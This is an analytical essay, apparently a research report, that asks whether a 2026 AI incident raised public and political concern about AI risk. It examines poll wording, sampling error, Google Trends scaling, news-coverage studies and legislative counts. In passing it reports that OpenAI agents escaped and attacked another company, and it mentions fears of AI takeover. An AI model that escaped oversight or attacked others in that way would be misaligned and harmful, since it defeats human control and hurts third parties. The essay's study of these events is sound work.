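The working definition of a wake-up call is a lasting rise in the share of people who treat AI risk as a priority. It was written for the public and policymakers, but AI laboratories come closest to meeting it. Within three months of the breach, their leaders had paused training, shelved a model and promised to let in outside evaluators. However, many of these people had worried about AI risk for years, so the change was probably in their willingness to act on it. They also kept building more capable systems.

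The evidence from governments is mixed. Von der Leyen changed her public position within days. Congress went from near silence at the start of September to three substantial bills in December. That shift is large enough to count if a large share of members now treat the subject as a priority, but a handful of sponsors can't establish that. Trump denied that there was a danger and refused restraints throughout, yet his government had begun to act on it. He signed the Accord, opened talks with China and set deadlines for auditors. Hashim and colleagues described one bill's licensing system as roughly what his administration was already doing informally.

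In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news about a slowdown and 55% thought slowing down would be good, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Those answers show that people were aware of the issue and expressed concern when asked, but salience was still very low, at the 1% that Gallup recorded the same month.

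## What opinion surveys show

Surveys can't easily show whether people have become more worried about AI, or more likely to bring it up unprompted, because different wording can shift results by 20 percentage points. The best evidence of a real change comes from pollsters who repeat a question word for word.

### Questions asked more than once

Our World in Data, a website that collects long-run statistics, notes that most surveys about AI measure opinion at only one point in time. It counts two by the polling firm YouGov among the few that track American attitudes over time, but neither measures concern about AI risk. One asks working adults how worried they are about automation of their jobs, and the other asks whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence.

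A more useful series from Pew Research Center asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In November 2021, 37% were more concerned than excited. The share was 38% in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT came out, and 52% in early August 2023. It then stayed almost level, at 51% in August 2024 and 50% in June 2025.

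That rise of 14 points in eight months is the closest thing to a sudden shift in the long-running surveys. Those months included the alarm of spring 2023, but they were also when millions of people first used a chatbot. The question is about daily life, so a parent worried about homework counts as much as someone worried about extinction. Concern of this kind then stayed level even when governments lost interest in 2024 and 2025, whereas Downs's cycle predicts that salience will fall.

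Monmouth University asked Americans how worried they were that intelligent machines could one day threaten the existence of the human race. In 2015, 44% were very or somewhat worried, and in January 2023, 55% were. The second poll came before GPT-4 and that spring's warnings about AI, so neither can explain the increase. The polls were eight years apart, and the increase could have happened at almost any time between them.

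Quinnipiac's 73% from September 2026 is not comparable with Monmouth's earlier figures because the questions were worded differently, so adding it to Monmouth's series would not show that concern is rising faster and faster. YouGov's figures show how much wording matters. In April 2023, 46% of Americans told YouGov they were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race, and in mid-2025 the figure was 43%. Monmouth had found 55% in January 2023. Warnings about AI grew louder between January and April 2023, so the nine-point gap between the two polls is very likely due to wording rather than a fall in concern.

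The Sentience Institute, a research group interested in the moral status of animals and machines, runs the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. It found that Americans became more opposed to building sentient AI between 2021 and 2023. In 2023, 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. The open letter calling for such a ban came two years later, so the support its campaign cited already existed.

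Two survey series cover the alarm of 2026. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 34% expected more good than harm. Quinnipiac described this as little changed from its March poll. The Hugging Face breach and Coxon's resignation happened between the two polls. If they had transformed how Americans felt about AI in general, these answers should have shifted somewhat, though people can become more afraid of a catastrophe without changing their minds about how AI will affect their daily lives.

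The other series is from Reuters/Ipsos, which began asking in March 2026 whether AI is having a negative effect on society. The Straits Times reported that 39% thought so in September, up from 36% in August and the highest share so far. The three-point rise could be due to chance. With 1,277 people surveyed in September and about as many in August, the standard error of the change (the amount it would typically vary by chance) is about 1.9 points, and the rise is only about one and a half times that.

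Answers to a question about jobs changed more. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reported that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. Americans had also grown more concerned over the year about AI's effects on the environment, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026). These narrower worries seem to have been growing before the September alarm, and people can hold either one without believing that AI could escape human control.

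British opinion of AI has been getting more negative for longer. In Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026), 38% of Britons thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, down from 46% in 2023. The share who said such products excited them fell by eight points in one year, to 29%. Ipsos suggests that AI hasn't delivered what was promised, since only about a third of Britons felt it had profoundly changed their daily lives. If disappointment explains the decline, the decline has little to do with AI risk, and disappointment might even make extinction warnings harder to believe.

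### The polls of September 2026

From 24 to 27 September, Quinnipiac asked 1,202 adults how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). In total, 73% were concerned (38% very and 35% somewhat), while 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all.

The same people worried more about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. When a Quinnipiac University poll asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous agents harming it. The poll came two months after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked another company. An AI-assisted attack by criminals or a hostile state would fit what most Americans already fear, and they might well blame the attackers rather than see it as a warning about AI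 itself.

In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, whose warnings had helped to frighten politicians over the previous month. People can believe that the warnings are sincere, as respondents in Politico's six-country poll tended to, and still not trust those leaders with the technology.

In four days of online interviews ending on 20 September, eight days after Amodei's essay, Reuters/Ipsos asked people about the slowdown and also which of two goals was more important. Of those interviewed, 73% chose developing AI safely and responsibly, and 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world. Trump had just rejected a slowdown on the ground that it would help China, so the question was a fairly direct test of his argument, and the result went against him. However, the wording favored the safety option, since few people will say they oppose being responsible.

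AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research institute NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reported that 64% thought the pace was too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. About three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans were worried about the pace, and people under 30 were more worried than those over 60. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and just as many wanted it to prioritise protecting workers.

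Respondents may have had quite different dangers in mind. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the AP that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He then brought up *The Terminator*, a film in which machines try to exterminate humanity, and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". He would probably count as concerned in all of these polls, but it is much less clear that he treats AI risk as a priority.

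### Outside the United States

Americans are unusually worried about AI. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, the median share of people who were more concerned than excited about AI was 34%, compared with about half in the United States and Italy and 16% in South Korea. Ipsos found a similar divide between countries in 2026. On average across 32 countries, 50% of people said that AI products made them nervous and 51% said that they were excited. In Britain, 62% said they were nervous, and Ipsos grouped it with the United States, Canada, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand as the more anxious countries.

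Surveys that include Nigeria, Vietnam and India generally find people there more optimistic about AI than Americans or Europeans. Part of the difference may come from sampling, because international pollsters often interview people online, and in poorer countries those with reliable internet access tend to be younger, richer and more urban than average. But sampling can't be the whole explanation, since South Koreans, almost all of whom are online, are also relaxed about AI. The optimism is plausible because new technology has recently improved many people's lives in fast-growing economies, and a chatbot may give people medical or legal advice they could not otherwise afford.

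People can be excited about AI products and still fear what later systems might do. In a December 2025 YouGov survey of 1,287 British adults, 75% said they were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, 29% of them very concerned. This is close to Quinnipiac's American figure of 73%, but YouGov collected it nine months earlier, before the alarm of 2026. The comparison is rough because the countries differ and the questions differ slightly, but it is a good reason not to attribute the 73% to that September's news. Quinnipiac might have found something similar a year earlier if it had asked.

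The harms Britons expect from AI are more ordinary. Britain's statistics office found that 81% expected AI to make fake information harder to recognise, 77% expected companies or others to use their data without consent, and 63% expected more cybercrime (ONS, 2026). Work Foundation's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* found that one in three thought AI could put their own job at risk, rising to nearly half of those under 50.

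### How the method affects the result

Support for slowing AI down is a good example of how much the question matters, because three pollsters measured it within about ten days:

- 55% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that slowing down would be a good thing.
- 64% told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast.
- 77% chose one of the two most cautious of Quinnipiac's four options. Of these, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

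A campaigner could truthfully quote any of these numbers, but much of the difference between them comes from the answer choices. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 13% called a slowdown a bad thing and about a third were unsure or didn't answer. Quinnipiac's more detailed options probably helped undecided people find one they could agree with. AP-NORC asked what was happening rather than what anyone should do about it.

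Uncertain respondents also explain part of another gap. In September 39% told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative effect on society, while 53% told Quinnipiac that it would do more harm than good in their lives. Half of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents gave no opinion either way, compared with 13% of Quinnipiac's. Quinnipiac interviews by telephone, where people who don't know usually have to say so to another person, which is harder than clicking "not sure" on a screen. Quinnipiac also asked about the future rather than the present, and many people who see little harm today may expect it later.

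Hedged wording makes it easier to agree. Someone can be "somewhat concerned" that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival while believing only that the danger is possible and unpleasant. A person who puts the chance at 1% could sensibly say yes, and so could Hubinger, who puts it above 10% within a decade. YouGov's question about AI causing the end of the human race is less hedged, which may be why it produces lower numbers. Headlines combine the "very" and "somewhat" concerned into one figure. The 38% who were very concerned are a better starting point for estimating how many people might act, though even that group includes many who will do nothing.

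Sponsors affect results mainly by choosing the questions. In 2023 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, reported that 72% of Americans preferred slowing AI down and 8% preferred speeding it up. The survey firm was reputable and the result was probably accurate, but the institute chose which options to offer. An industry group could ask whether America should fall behind China and get an equally accurate result that supported its own position. News organisations also have reasons to want striking results. Quinnipiac's headline was about human survival, though more of its respondents worried about misuse.

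Worry about AI is widespread in both open and randomly recruited survey panels. Some online firms let anyone join their panels, which tends to attract people who are comfortable with technology, while Pew and AP-NORC recruit members at random, mostly by post. Having too many heavy internet users in a sample could distort the exact figures, but it is unlikely to explain the majorities who want more caution, since these also appear in telephone polls and randomly recruited panels.

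### What people name on their own

The share of people who express concern about AI falls as questions require them to give it more importance. These polls are all from September and October 2026, and the Pew figure of 44% comes from *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026).

| Poll | Who answered | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | 1,202 adults | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
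| AP-NORC, September | 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast | 64% |
| Hartig, for Pew, October | Registered voters | AI is very important to their vote | 44% |
| AP-NORC, October | 1,119 adults | AI is among the most important issues for their vote | 35% |
| Gallup, September | About 1,000 adults | Named computers or technology as the most important problem | 1% |

By far the steepest drop comes at the end, when respondents have to bring up AI themselves. Gallup's category, "the advancement of computers or technology", stood at 1% in both August and September 2026, after being below 0.5% in every month from January to July except April, according to Gallup (2026). It was also 1% in April and in December 2025, in results that Gallup (2026) published in May. The August and September figures therefore only matched a level that the category had reached twice before OpenAI's agents escaped.

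Sampling error is another reason not to read much into it. The standard error of a share *p* in a sample of *n* people is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a share of 1% in a sample of 1,000, this is √(0.01 × 0.99/1,000), or about 0.3 percentage points.

That formula assumes a simple random sample. Pollsters count some respondents more heavily than others so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age and education, and this weighting increases the error. The factor by which the variance (the standard error squared) increases is called the design effect. AP-NORC's September sample of 2,140 would have a margin of error of about 2.1 points under simple random sampling, but AP-NORC reported 2.9. Squaring the ratio gives a design effect of about 1.9, so weighting and other features of the design nearly doubled the variance. If Gallup's design effect is similar, the standard error at 1%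 is more than 0.4 points.

Suppose the true readings were 0.4% in July and 1% in August. The standard error of the difference between two such polls is about 0.5 points, only slightly less than the 0.6-point rise. If opinion had not changed, chance would still produce a gap at least this big, in either direction, about a quarter of the time. The rise may also have been much smaller than 0.6 points, because Gallup rounds its results. Four people in 1,000 appear as less than 0.5%, while five appear as 1%. Terrorism made the same move between August and September, and such a small change is weak evidence of a shift in opinion.

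If a real wake-up call brought AI risk even a fraction of the attention that terrorism got in 2001 or Covid got in 2020, the change in survey results would be too large for rounding to explain.

September's poll may also have come too early. Gallup dates it from 1 September, and in 2025 the September interviews ran from the 2nd to the 16th. If the 2026 interviews kept a similar schedule and were spread evenly, nearly half took place before Coxon resigned on the 8th and almost three quarters before Amodei published his essay on the 12th. On that schedule, the 1% mostly reflects opinion after the Hugging Face breach but before the alarm in Washington. It shows that the breach did not make AI a top problem for many people, but it doesn't rule out that later events in September did.

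Surveys of voters in October make a large shift in attention to AI unlikely. Pew asked voters in an open-ended question what mattered to them, and the economy came first. Government ethics came second with only 9%, according to UA.News' *War with Iran ranks among key US midterm issues*, so AI can't have had more than that. Because 9% would still be a huge increase on Gallup's 1%, the result leaves room for a modest wake-up call but rules out a dramatic one.

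From 1 to 19 October, before the midterm elections, Gallup also asked 1,057 registered voters how important each of 11 listed issues was to their vote, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*. Half called the economy extremely important, and half said the same of healthcare, 47% of the war in Iran and about 40% of immigration. Only 30% said so of data centre construction, even though 72% of Americans had told Quinnipiac that they would oppose an AI data centre in their own community. Climate change came last at 29%. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) noted that Democrats gave most of the issues more importance than Republicans did.

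An issue's rank also depends on what else is on the list. Emerson College put AI regulation just behind immigration and petrol prices in September, much higher than one would expect from the other polls. Splitting economic worries into several items can reduce the share choosing each one and raise the rank of other issues. Open-ended questions avoid this problem, but someone has to sort the answers afterwards. In June, Napolitan News Service (2026) reported that foreign affairs was voters' second biggest issue at 15%, a total it reached by adding foreign policy (7%), Iran (5%) and war (3%).

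Gallup's sorting of answers could also hide some concern about AI, for example by counting fears about jobs under unemployment. But only 1% of answers in September fell into that category, and adding all of them to AI's share would raise it to only about 2%. Gallup filed a further 5% under "other non-economic" problems, and some of those answers could have mentioned data centres or an AI company. The true share is probably above 1%, but no plausible sorting would bring it near the 30% who named the government and poor leadership.

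### Shallow worry, or worry crowded out

The gap between 73% and 1% may mean that the worry is shallow. People will offer opinions even on things they know nothing about. When George Bishop and colleagues (1980) asked Americans whether to repeal a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, about a third gave a view. Answers about AI must mean more than that, because AI is real and most Americans had followed the news about a slowdown. But people can follow that news without having considered whether machines might kill everybody, and many may simply agree that it sounds bad.

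The public's apparent willingness to make sacrifices for AI safety is also weaker than it looks. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development, but respondents would not expect to lose anything from the delay. Nobody asked them whether they would give up a tool they used at work, or accept a lower pension because technology shares had fallen. Downs argued that interest declines when people learn what they would lose from a solution, and these polls do not test whether this would happen with AI.

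The other reading is that the worry is real but people have more urgent problems to name than superintelligence. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,062 adults from 28 September to 4 October 2026 and found 74% very concerned about the price of petrol and energy, up from 43% in January, before the war with Iran. For the price of food and consumer goods, the figure was 73%. AP's *Frustrated with Trump, voters overwhelmingly want change in Washington*, a report on its October poll, quoted a 65-year-old woman in Georgia who said people could barely afford anything.

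I think Pew's survey also contains the best evidence that low salience doesn't make a worry shallow. Half of Americans were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy, and 48% were very concerned about people being unable to find work. Yet in Gallup's September poll, only 1% named unemployment and 1% named technology. Healthcare is an even clearer example. Nobody doubts that Americans really worry about medical bills, and 69% told Pew they were very concerned about the cost of healthcare, but only 3% named healthcare to Gallup. A large gap between prompted concern and salience is normal for almost every issue, since only a few can be anyone's first answer.

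That removes the main argument for shallowness, but it doesn't show that crowding out is the whole explanation. In AP-NORC's October poll, people could pick as many important issues as they liked, so choosing prices didn't stop anyone from also choosing AI. Of those polled, 69% chose healthcare, 64% chose the war in Iran and 35% chose AI. Gallup also lets respondents give more than one answer, and in September their answers added up to 133%.

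If other worries strongly crowd out AI, concern about AI should rise when those worries ease. Gallup's monthly figures allow a crude check. Between June and July 2026, the share of Americans naming an economic problem fell from 36% to 28%. The shares naming immigration, the government and various smaller problems rose, but technology stayed below 0.5%. One month is weak evidence, and this one came before OpenAI admitted that the escaped agents were its own. Still, it suggests that cheaper petrol alone would not make AI a leading issue. People might instead name other long-standing complaints, such as dissatisfaction with the government, which has been near the top for years.

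A simpler reason a seriously worried person might never mention AI to Gallup is that the question is about the most important problem facing the country *today*. Someone who expects AI to become catastrophic in 2035 can honestly answer "inflation". Climate change has the same difficulty. Only 1% named the environment in September, although 29% of voters called climate change extremely important a month later. Gallup's question may therefore be slow to register concern about a danger that lies mostly in the future, until people think it has arrived.

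The lack of a political outlet may also matter. Pew Research Center found that 51% of Americans agreed with neither party on AI policy, and in the AP-NORC poll few people thought either party had an advantage on AI. The truck driver who felt he could do nothing about AI was in a sense describing the same situation. A voter who cares about abortion or guns, by contrast, knows which candidate is on her side and constantly hears both parties discuss the subject. If one party adopted AI as an issue, its supporters might start naming it in surveys even if they were no more frightened of it.

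The same pattern appears outside the United States. Three quarters of Britons told YouGov they were concerned about a threat to humanity from AI, but the issues people most often named to the ONS in June 2026 were the cost of living (88%), the health service (78%) and the economy (70%), even though they could name more than one. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) reports that the leading themes in its 2025 survey of 107 countries were the economy, work, governance and safety.

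So the crowding-out explanation is closer to the truth, though AI would rank in the middle even if nothing crowded it out. People also worry mostly about jobs, misuse, false information and data centres. The share who have a serious and considered fear of AI risk itself is probably well below the 38% who told Quinnipiac they were very concerned, but no survey gives a precise figure.

The precedents cast doubt on how much prompted concern about AI affects whether a disaster would make the issue salient. Far fewer Americans worried about terrorism in 2000 than are now concerned about AI, yet terrorism's salience soared within a month of the 2001 attacks, so a high level of prompted concern was not necessary for a sudden rise. After Three Mile Island, approval of new nuclear plants fell sharply but the issue's salience hardly moved, so a large change in prompted opinion was not sufficient. The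 73% is therefore a poor guide to whether or when AI's salience will rise suddenly, and a forecaster who could watch only one number would do better with Gallup's 1%.

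## What news coverage and search data show

Gallup asks its most-important-problem question once a month, so it can't separate the effect of Jacob Coxon's resignation from that of Dario Amodei's essay four days later. News articles, Google searches, Wikipedia visits and social media posts can be counted daily, and people produce them without being prompted by a pollster. These counts suggest that extinction is a small part of AI news and that warnings about it set off bursts of searching that fade. The counts are also easy to misread, including the most striking figures from September 2026, which are among the least informative.

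### What each record counts

A count of news articles measures what editors published, which may have little to do with what people read. If a hundred papers reprint one agency report, the count rises by a hundred. The count also depends on which keywords are used, so a story about a chipmaker's share price can count as AI news.

Wikipedia publishes the absolute number of daily visits to each article, which makes it easier to compare one year with another. But a visit may come from a student writing an essay or a program collecting text, and readers interested in one event are spread across many articles.

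View counts on social media mostly measure how widely something spread, and campaigners can pay for that. ControlAI, a British group that campaigns against superintelligence, got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), while one paid collaboration got 1.6 million views.

Google Trends, the most popular source for this kind of argument, needs more explanation because its numbers are not counts at all.

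### How Google Trends shrinks the past

Google takes a sample of searches and divides the number for a given term by the number of all searches in the same place and period. It then scales the results from 0 to 100 by dividing each week's share by the largest share on the chart and multiplying by 100, according to Google News Initiative, the company's training site for journalists.

Suppose that searches for some phrase about AI and extinction had followed this course (the numbers are invented, and the scores are rounded):

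| Week | Searches per 100 million | Score on a chart ending in 2025 | Score on a chart ending in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quiet week in early 2023 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Late May 2023 | 40 | 100 | 4 |
| November 2023 | 8 | 20 | 1 |
| September 2026 | 1,000 | (not yet happened) | 100 |

The 2023 searches are the same in both charts, but their peak is 100 on the first and 4 on the second. People searched for the phrase four times as often in November 2023 as in the quiet week, a difference that is hard to see on the second chart. The first chart can also mislead, because its peak of 100 looks like mass alarm but represents 40 searches in 100 million. Every series with enough data reaches 100 somewhere, so the score alone is not evidence that many people were searching.

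The same thing happens when two phrases share a chart, because the more popular one sets the scale for both. A researcher can avoid this by saving the old series before a new spike arrives, or by including the same steady comparison term on every chart. For comparing one spike with another, a term about as popular as the phrase being studied works better than the foods, celebrities or weather that Google suggests. Those give a sense of scale, but they would reduce a rare phrase to zero.

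Google's search data is also less reliable for rare phrases. Google shows 0 when very few people search for a term, and it can't always remove automated searches. It adds random noise to protect privacy, which can look like a spike. In 2025, search interest in "AI risk" and "AI safety" jumped on 5 June, stayed high through 1 August and dropped back the next day. Public interest doesn't usually end overnight, so automated searches or a change in Google's data seem likelier causes than the one someone suggested, a European Commission consultation on AI rules that opened on 6 June.

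### How much AI news is about extinction

For most of the past few decades, press coverage of AI was mainly optimistic. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) covered thirty years of *New York Times* articles and found two to three times as many optimistic ones as pessimistic ones. Both kinds multiplied after 2009. The paper also found that worry about losing control of AI had grown in the last years of the period. A study summarised in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) found that business and technology were the main subjects of AI coverage in five large American newspapers between 2009 and 2018.

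ChatGPT changed the amount of AI coverage much more than its tone. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compared 5,846 articles from popular English-language news sites, published in the six months before and after the chatbot's release. Coverage of AI rose about tenfold, while the share of articles with language about danger or risk rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. The number of articles with such language therefore rose about twelvefold, nearly all of it because there was more AI news overall. The study counted words such as "risk", "harm" and "safe", so the total could include articles about topics like cheating in exams.

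*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) gives the best separate count of extinction coverage. The researchers collected English-language articles about AI published between January 2022 and October 2024, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to list the negative effects each one described. They found 16,312 articles, from 27 countries, that described at least one. About half of these covered harm to society, such as lost jobs or political deception, and a third covered legal matters such as privacy and discrimination. Existential risk, which here included loss of control, appeared in 7.24%, or about 1,180 articles. That is just under 3% of all the AI articles they analysed, including those with no negative effects.

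The figure is rough. Allaham and colleagues could open only 26% of the articles they wanted, largely because of paywalls, and in a sample they checked, GPT-4o had put 14.6% of the harms in a plainly wrong category. The period also combines the alarm of 2023 with the quieter months that followed, so the 7% average could hide a sharp spike. If outlets published equally often throughout, 15% for seven months and 5% for the other twenty-seven would produce the same average.

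*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a study by the same researchers covering six countries over the same period, found that 20% of the American articles about AI's harms dealt with "AI system safety, failures and limitations". That figure is much higher, but the category is broader, including chatbots with weak guardrails as well as human extinction. Within that category, left-leaning American outlets mostly wrote about weak guardrails, while right-leaning ones wrote about extinction and loss of control. The global study found a similar tilt, with existential risk in 9.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% from left-leaning ones. The American comparison depends on only about 460 articles from right-leaning outlets, so it is less reliable than the global one.

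### Did the warnings of 2023 leave any interest behind?

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that prominent warnings about extinction received heavy coverage but did not produce lasting public interest. In their worldwide search data from August 2021 to September 2025, searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the extinction statement was released, and the Bletchley summit had little effect. This is consistent with a brief spike, but it is impossible to tell whether it lasted days or weeks without the weekly figures.

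The claim is less well supported for interest in regulation. Trippenbach and colleagues say there is little evidence that the warnings made people more interested in regulating AI, but the chart they cite for this plots only "AI extinction". They plot "AI regulation" on another chart with "AI suicide", which rose sharply in August 2025 after the news about Adam Raine. On that shared scale, "near zero" only means small compared with the Raine spike, so searches about regulation could have tripled in June 2023 without a visible rise.

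They also attribute the later rise in searches about regulation to the Raine story. That is plausible, but new European rules for general-purpose AI models took effect the same month, and companies had reason to look them up. The researchers call search data "illustrative but limited". Their survey in five countries, where people ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment, better supports their broader argument.

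Their captions also describe searches for "AI extinction" as growing unevenly from a very low base, so the level between spikes may have been rising even though each spike faded. A forecaster would want to know whether it was, because a rising level is closer to the gradual change that Katja Grace expects. Some of the growth is misleading, however, because a second, smaller peak in August 2025 was a by-product of the searches about suicide.

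By early 2026, it was obvious to people who followed the subject that attention to AI risk had faded. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy wrote "And then: we moved on" in *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (March 2026). This was an impression, given without a count, and attention returned within six months.

### The spike of September 2026

Independent en Español's *¿Cómo sobrevivir a un apocalipsis de IA?* reported that Google searches for "will AI kill us all" rose by more than 5,000% from August to September, the month of Coxon's post.

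A rise of 5,000% means 51 times as many searches, but Independent en Español gave no starting figure, so searches could have risen from 20 to about 1,000 or from 20,000 to about a million. Noise is unlikely to explain all of the jump, given its timing and size. But the jump doesn't show that more people searched than in 2023, because the published figures for the two years use different search phrases and scales.

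The percentage is more useful as evidence that few people searched for that question in August, if searches were 51 times higher in September. The Hugging Face breach was already public in August, so this fits the view that insiders' warnings frightened the public more than the breach did. It isn't conclusive, because people often search for words they have just read, and "kill us all" was Coxon's phrase. Someone alarmed by the breach would more likely have searched for OpenAI or Hugging Face.

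It is harder to establish how long the interest lasted, partly because the vocabulary changed. *Trump's super intelligence is rapidly catching up in the USA* (Cawley, 2026) reported on 13 October that American searches for "super intelligence" had tripled while interest in AI under its usual name was falling. Trump had adopted the term as his new name for AI, and it drew little notice outside the United States. Searches for "artificial intelligence" alone would therefore have shown attention declining, and a researcher who looked only at "super intelligence" might have mistaken the change of name for growing fear.

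Talk of catastrophe was still common online at the start of November, but Walker (2026), in *The internet's latest obsession*, found that it included nuclear war and financial collapse as well as AI takeover. That mix makes another set of September figures hard to interpret. Searches for what people need to survive rose by 1,026%, and searches for water purification tablets, foraging guides and making stone tools rose by more than 500%. Independent en Español linked these increases to fear of an AI apocalypse. But the United States was also at war with Iran, and a historian working with the app company that analysed the trend thought people might just find older ways of life comforting when technology changes quickly.

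### Worry, curiosity or commerce

Search records can't show why someone searched for a phrase. The commercial site VIP-Grinders estimated how often Americans search for 47 AI-related phrases, in a study covered in The News International's *AI anxiety rankings*. "AI in healthcare" came first, with about 250,000 searches a year. VIP-Grinders treated these searches as anxiety, but hospital managers, software sellers and nursing students presumably account for many of them.

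Americans also searched for "will AI take over the world" nearly five times as often as "will AI take my job". Surveys and message tests find the opposite order, with jobs well ahead of extinction. Perhaps people find the takeover question more fun to ask. Workers who fear for their jobs may also search for vacancies or training courses instead.

These estimates warrant caution because five states (California, New York, Texas, Wyoming and Vermont) account for all of the study's national total of 1.13 million. If the estimates are roughly right, though, search volumes are low. The study put "superintelligence" at 45,600 searches a year in the United States, or about 125 a day. At that volume, searches by students in a few university courses could change the trend.

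### Whether the press leads or follows

News coverage could frighten the public, report fears that researchers and politicians have already expressed, or do both at different times. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* cites research that found ordinary citizens largely absent from AI coverage, which suggests that the press mostly follows prominent people. Its own analysis of nearly 25,000 articles found that coverage rose sharply around major AI releases and policy debates.

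The spikes in attention to extinction fit this pattern. In May 2023, searches peaked when scientists and company heads published their statement. In September 2026, Coxon's post reached a very large audience before Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described the panic a day later. Journalists then brought the warning to people who don't use X.

Stories about people whom AI has already hurt seem to gain attention differently from warnings about predicted harm. Searches for "AI suicide" rose in April 2023, October 2024 and August 2025, each time after journalists had reported a particular death. Those stories didn't need a famous scientist to vouch for them, and state attorneys general took up the subject after coverage of the Raine case. The press may therefore be early to raise visible harm but cover predicted harm after others have raised it, though a few episodes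 are weak evidence for a general pattern.

Daily data could test this better. A researcher could check whether Tuesday's articles help predict Wednesday's searches after controlling for Tuesday's searches, and then whether Tuesday's searches help predict Wednesday's articles. If prominent people drive both searches and coverage, their statements should come before the rise in each. But much of the movement happens within a day, and campaigners often brief reporters in advance, so a statement and its coverage appear in the same hour. Google provides hourly search data for short periods, which would help with the first problem but not the second.

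Even if concern clearly followed coverage, that wouldn't prove the coverage caused it, since one shocking event can produce both. Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg (2007) addressed this problem in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* by looking at what else was in the news when foreign disasters happened. The United States was less likely to send relief if a disaster happened during the Olympics or another big story, when there was less room to report it. Since the Olympics don't affect how severe a disaster is, the difference suggests that coverage itself influenced relief decisions.

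The same method would compare AI warnings published on busy news days with those published on quiet ones. Lichtenberg counted at least five notable resignations or joint statements over safety at leading AI companies since 2023, which is far too few. The comparison would also have to include the dozens of smaller warnings that hardly anyone noticed.

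## What policymakers say and do

Politicians leave a fuller record than voters do. Parliaments publish transcripts, committees publish witness lists, and every bill has named sponsors. A sudden rise in policymakers' attention to AI risk can still be hard to detect, because most of the standard counts cover AI in general, and the fastest-rising ones measure activity that doesn't commit anyone to anything.

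### From speeches to lawsuits

The table runs from the cheapest signs of attention to the most expensive.

| Sign of attention | What it takes | How a count can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches and posts | One politician and a few minutes | A few members do most of the talking |
| Mentions in parliament | A turn to speak | Praise for AI counts the same as alarm |
| Hearings | A willing committee chair | The subject may be chips, jobs or China |
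| Letters and inquiries | Signatures and staff time | A letter may only ask someone else to act |
| Bills introduced | One sponsor | Most never get a vote |
| Laws passed | A majority, and usually a signature from a president or governor | Many concern deepfakes, schools or government purchasing |
| Budgets | Money that other programmes wanted | Most of it buys or develops AI |
| Enforcement | Investigators, evidence and a defendant with lawyers | Prosecutors may use laws that never mention AI |

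The signs of attention that take the least effort rise first because one politician can produce them alone and they don't hurt anyone's interests. A law needs drafting, a majority and time on the floor, and companies can object at each step. Enforcement can begin only after someone appears to have broken a law already in force. *2025 State of State AI Policy*, a review by the tracking service MultiState.ai, counted 634 AI bills and 99 new laws in the American states in 2024, then 1,208 bills (up 91%) and 144 laws (up 45%) in 2025.

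What policymakers say about AI risk sometimes predicts what they later do, but talk can also replace action. A legislator who has held a hearing, for example, can tell worried constituents that he is dealing with the problem.

### Mentions, hearings and private opinions

Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*, part of an annual index of AI statistics, counts mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries. Mentions rose 21.3%, from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024, more than nine times the number in 2016. The 2024 average was only about 25 per country, so one active committee could change a small country's total. The totals also depend heavily on the counting method. The previous year's edition gave 2,175 mentions for 2023, with Britain first at 405. The later downward revision of 618 mentions is larger than the increase of 332 reported for 2024.

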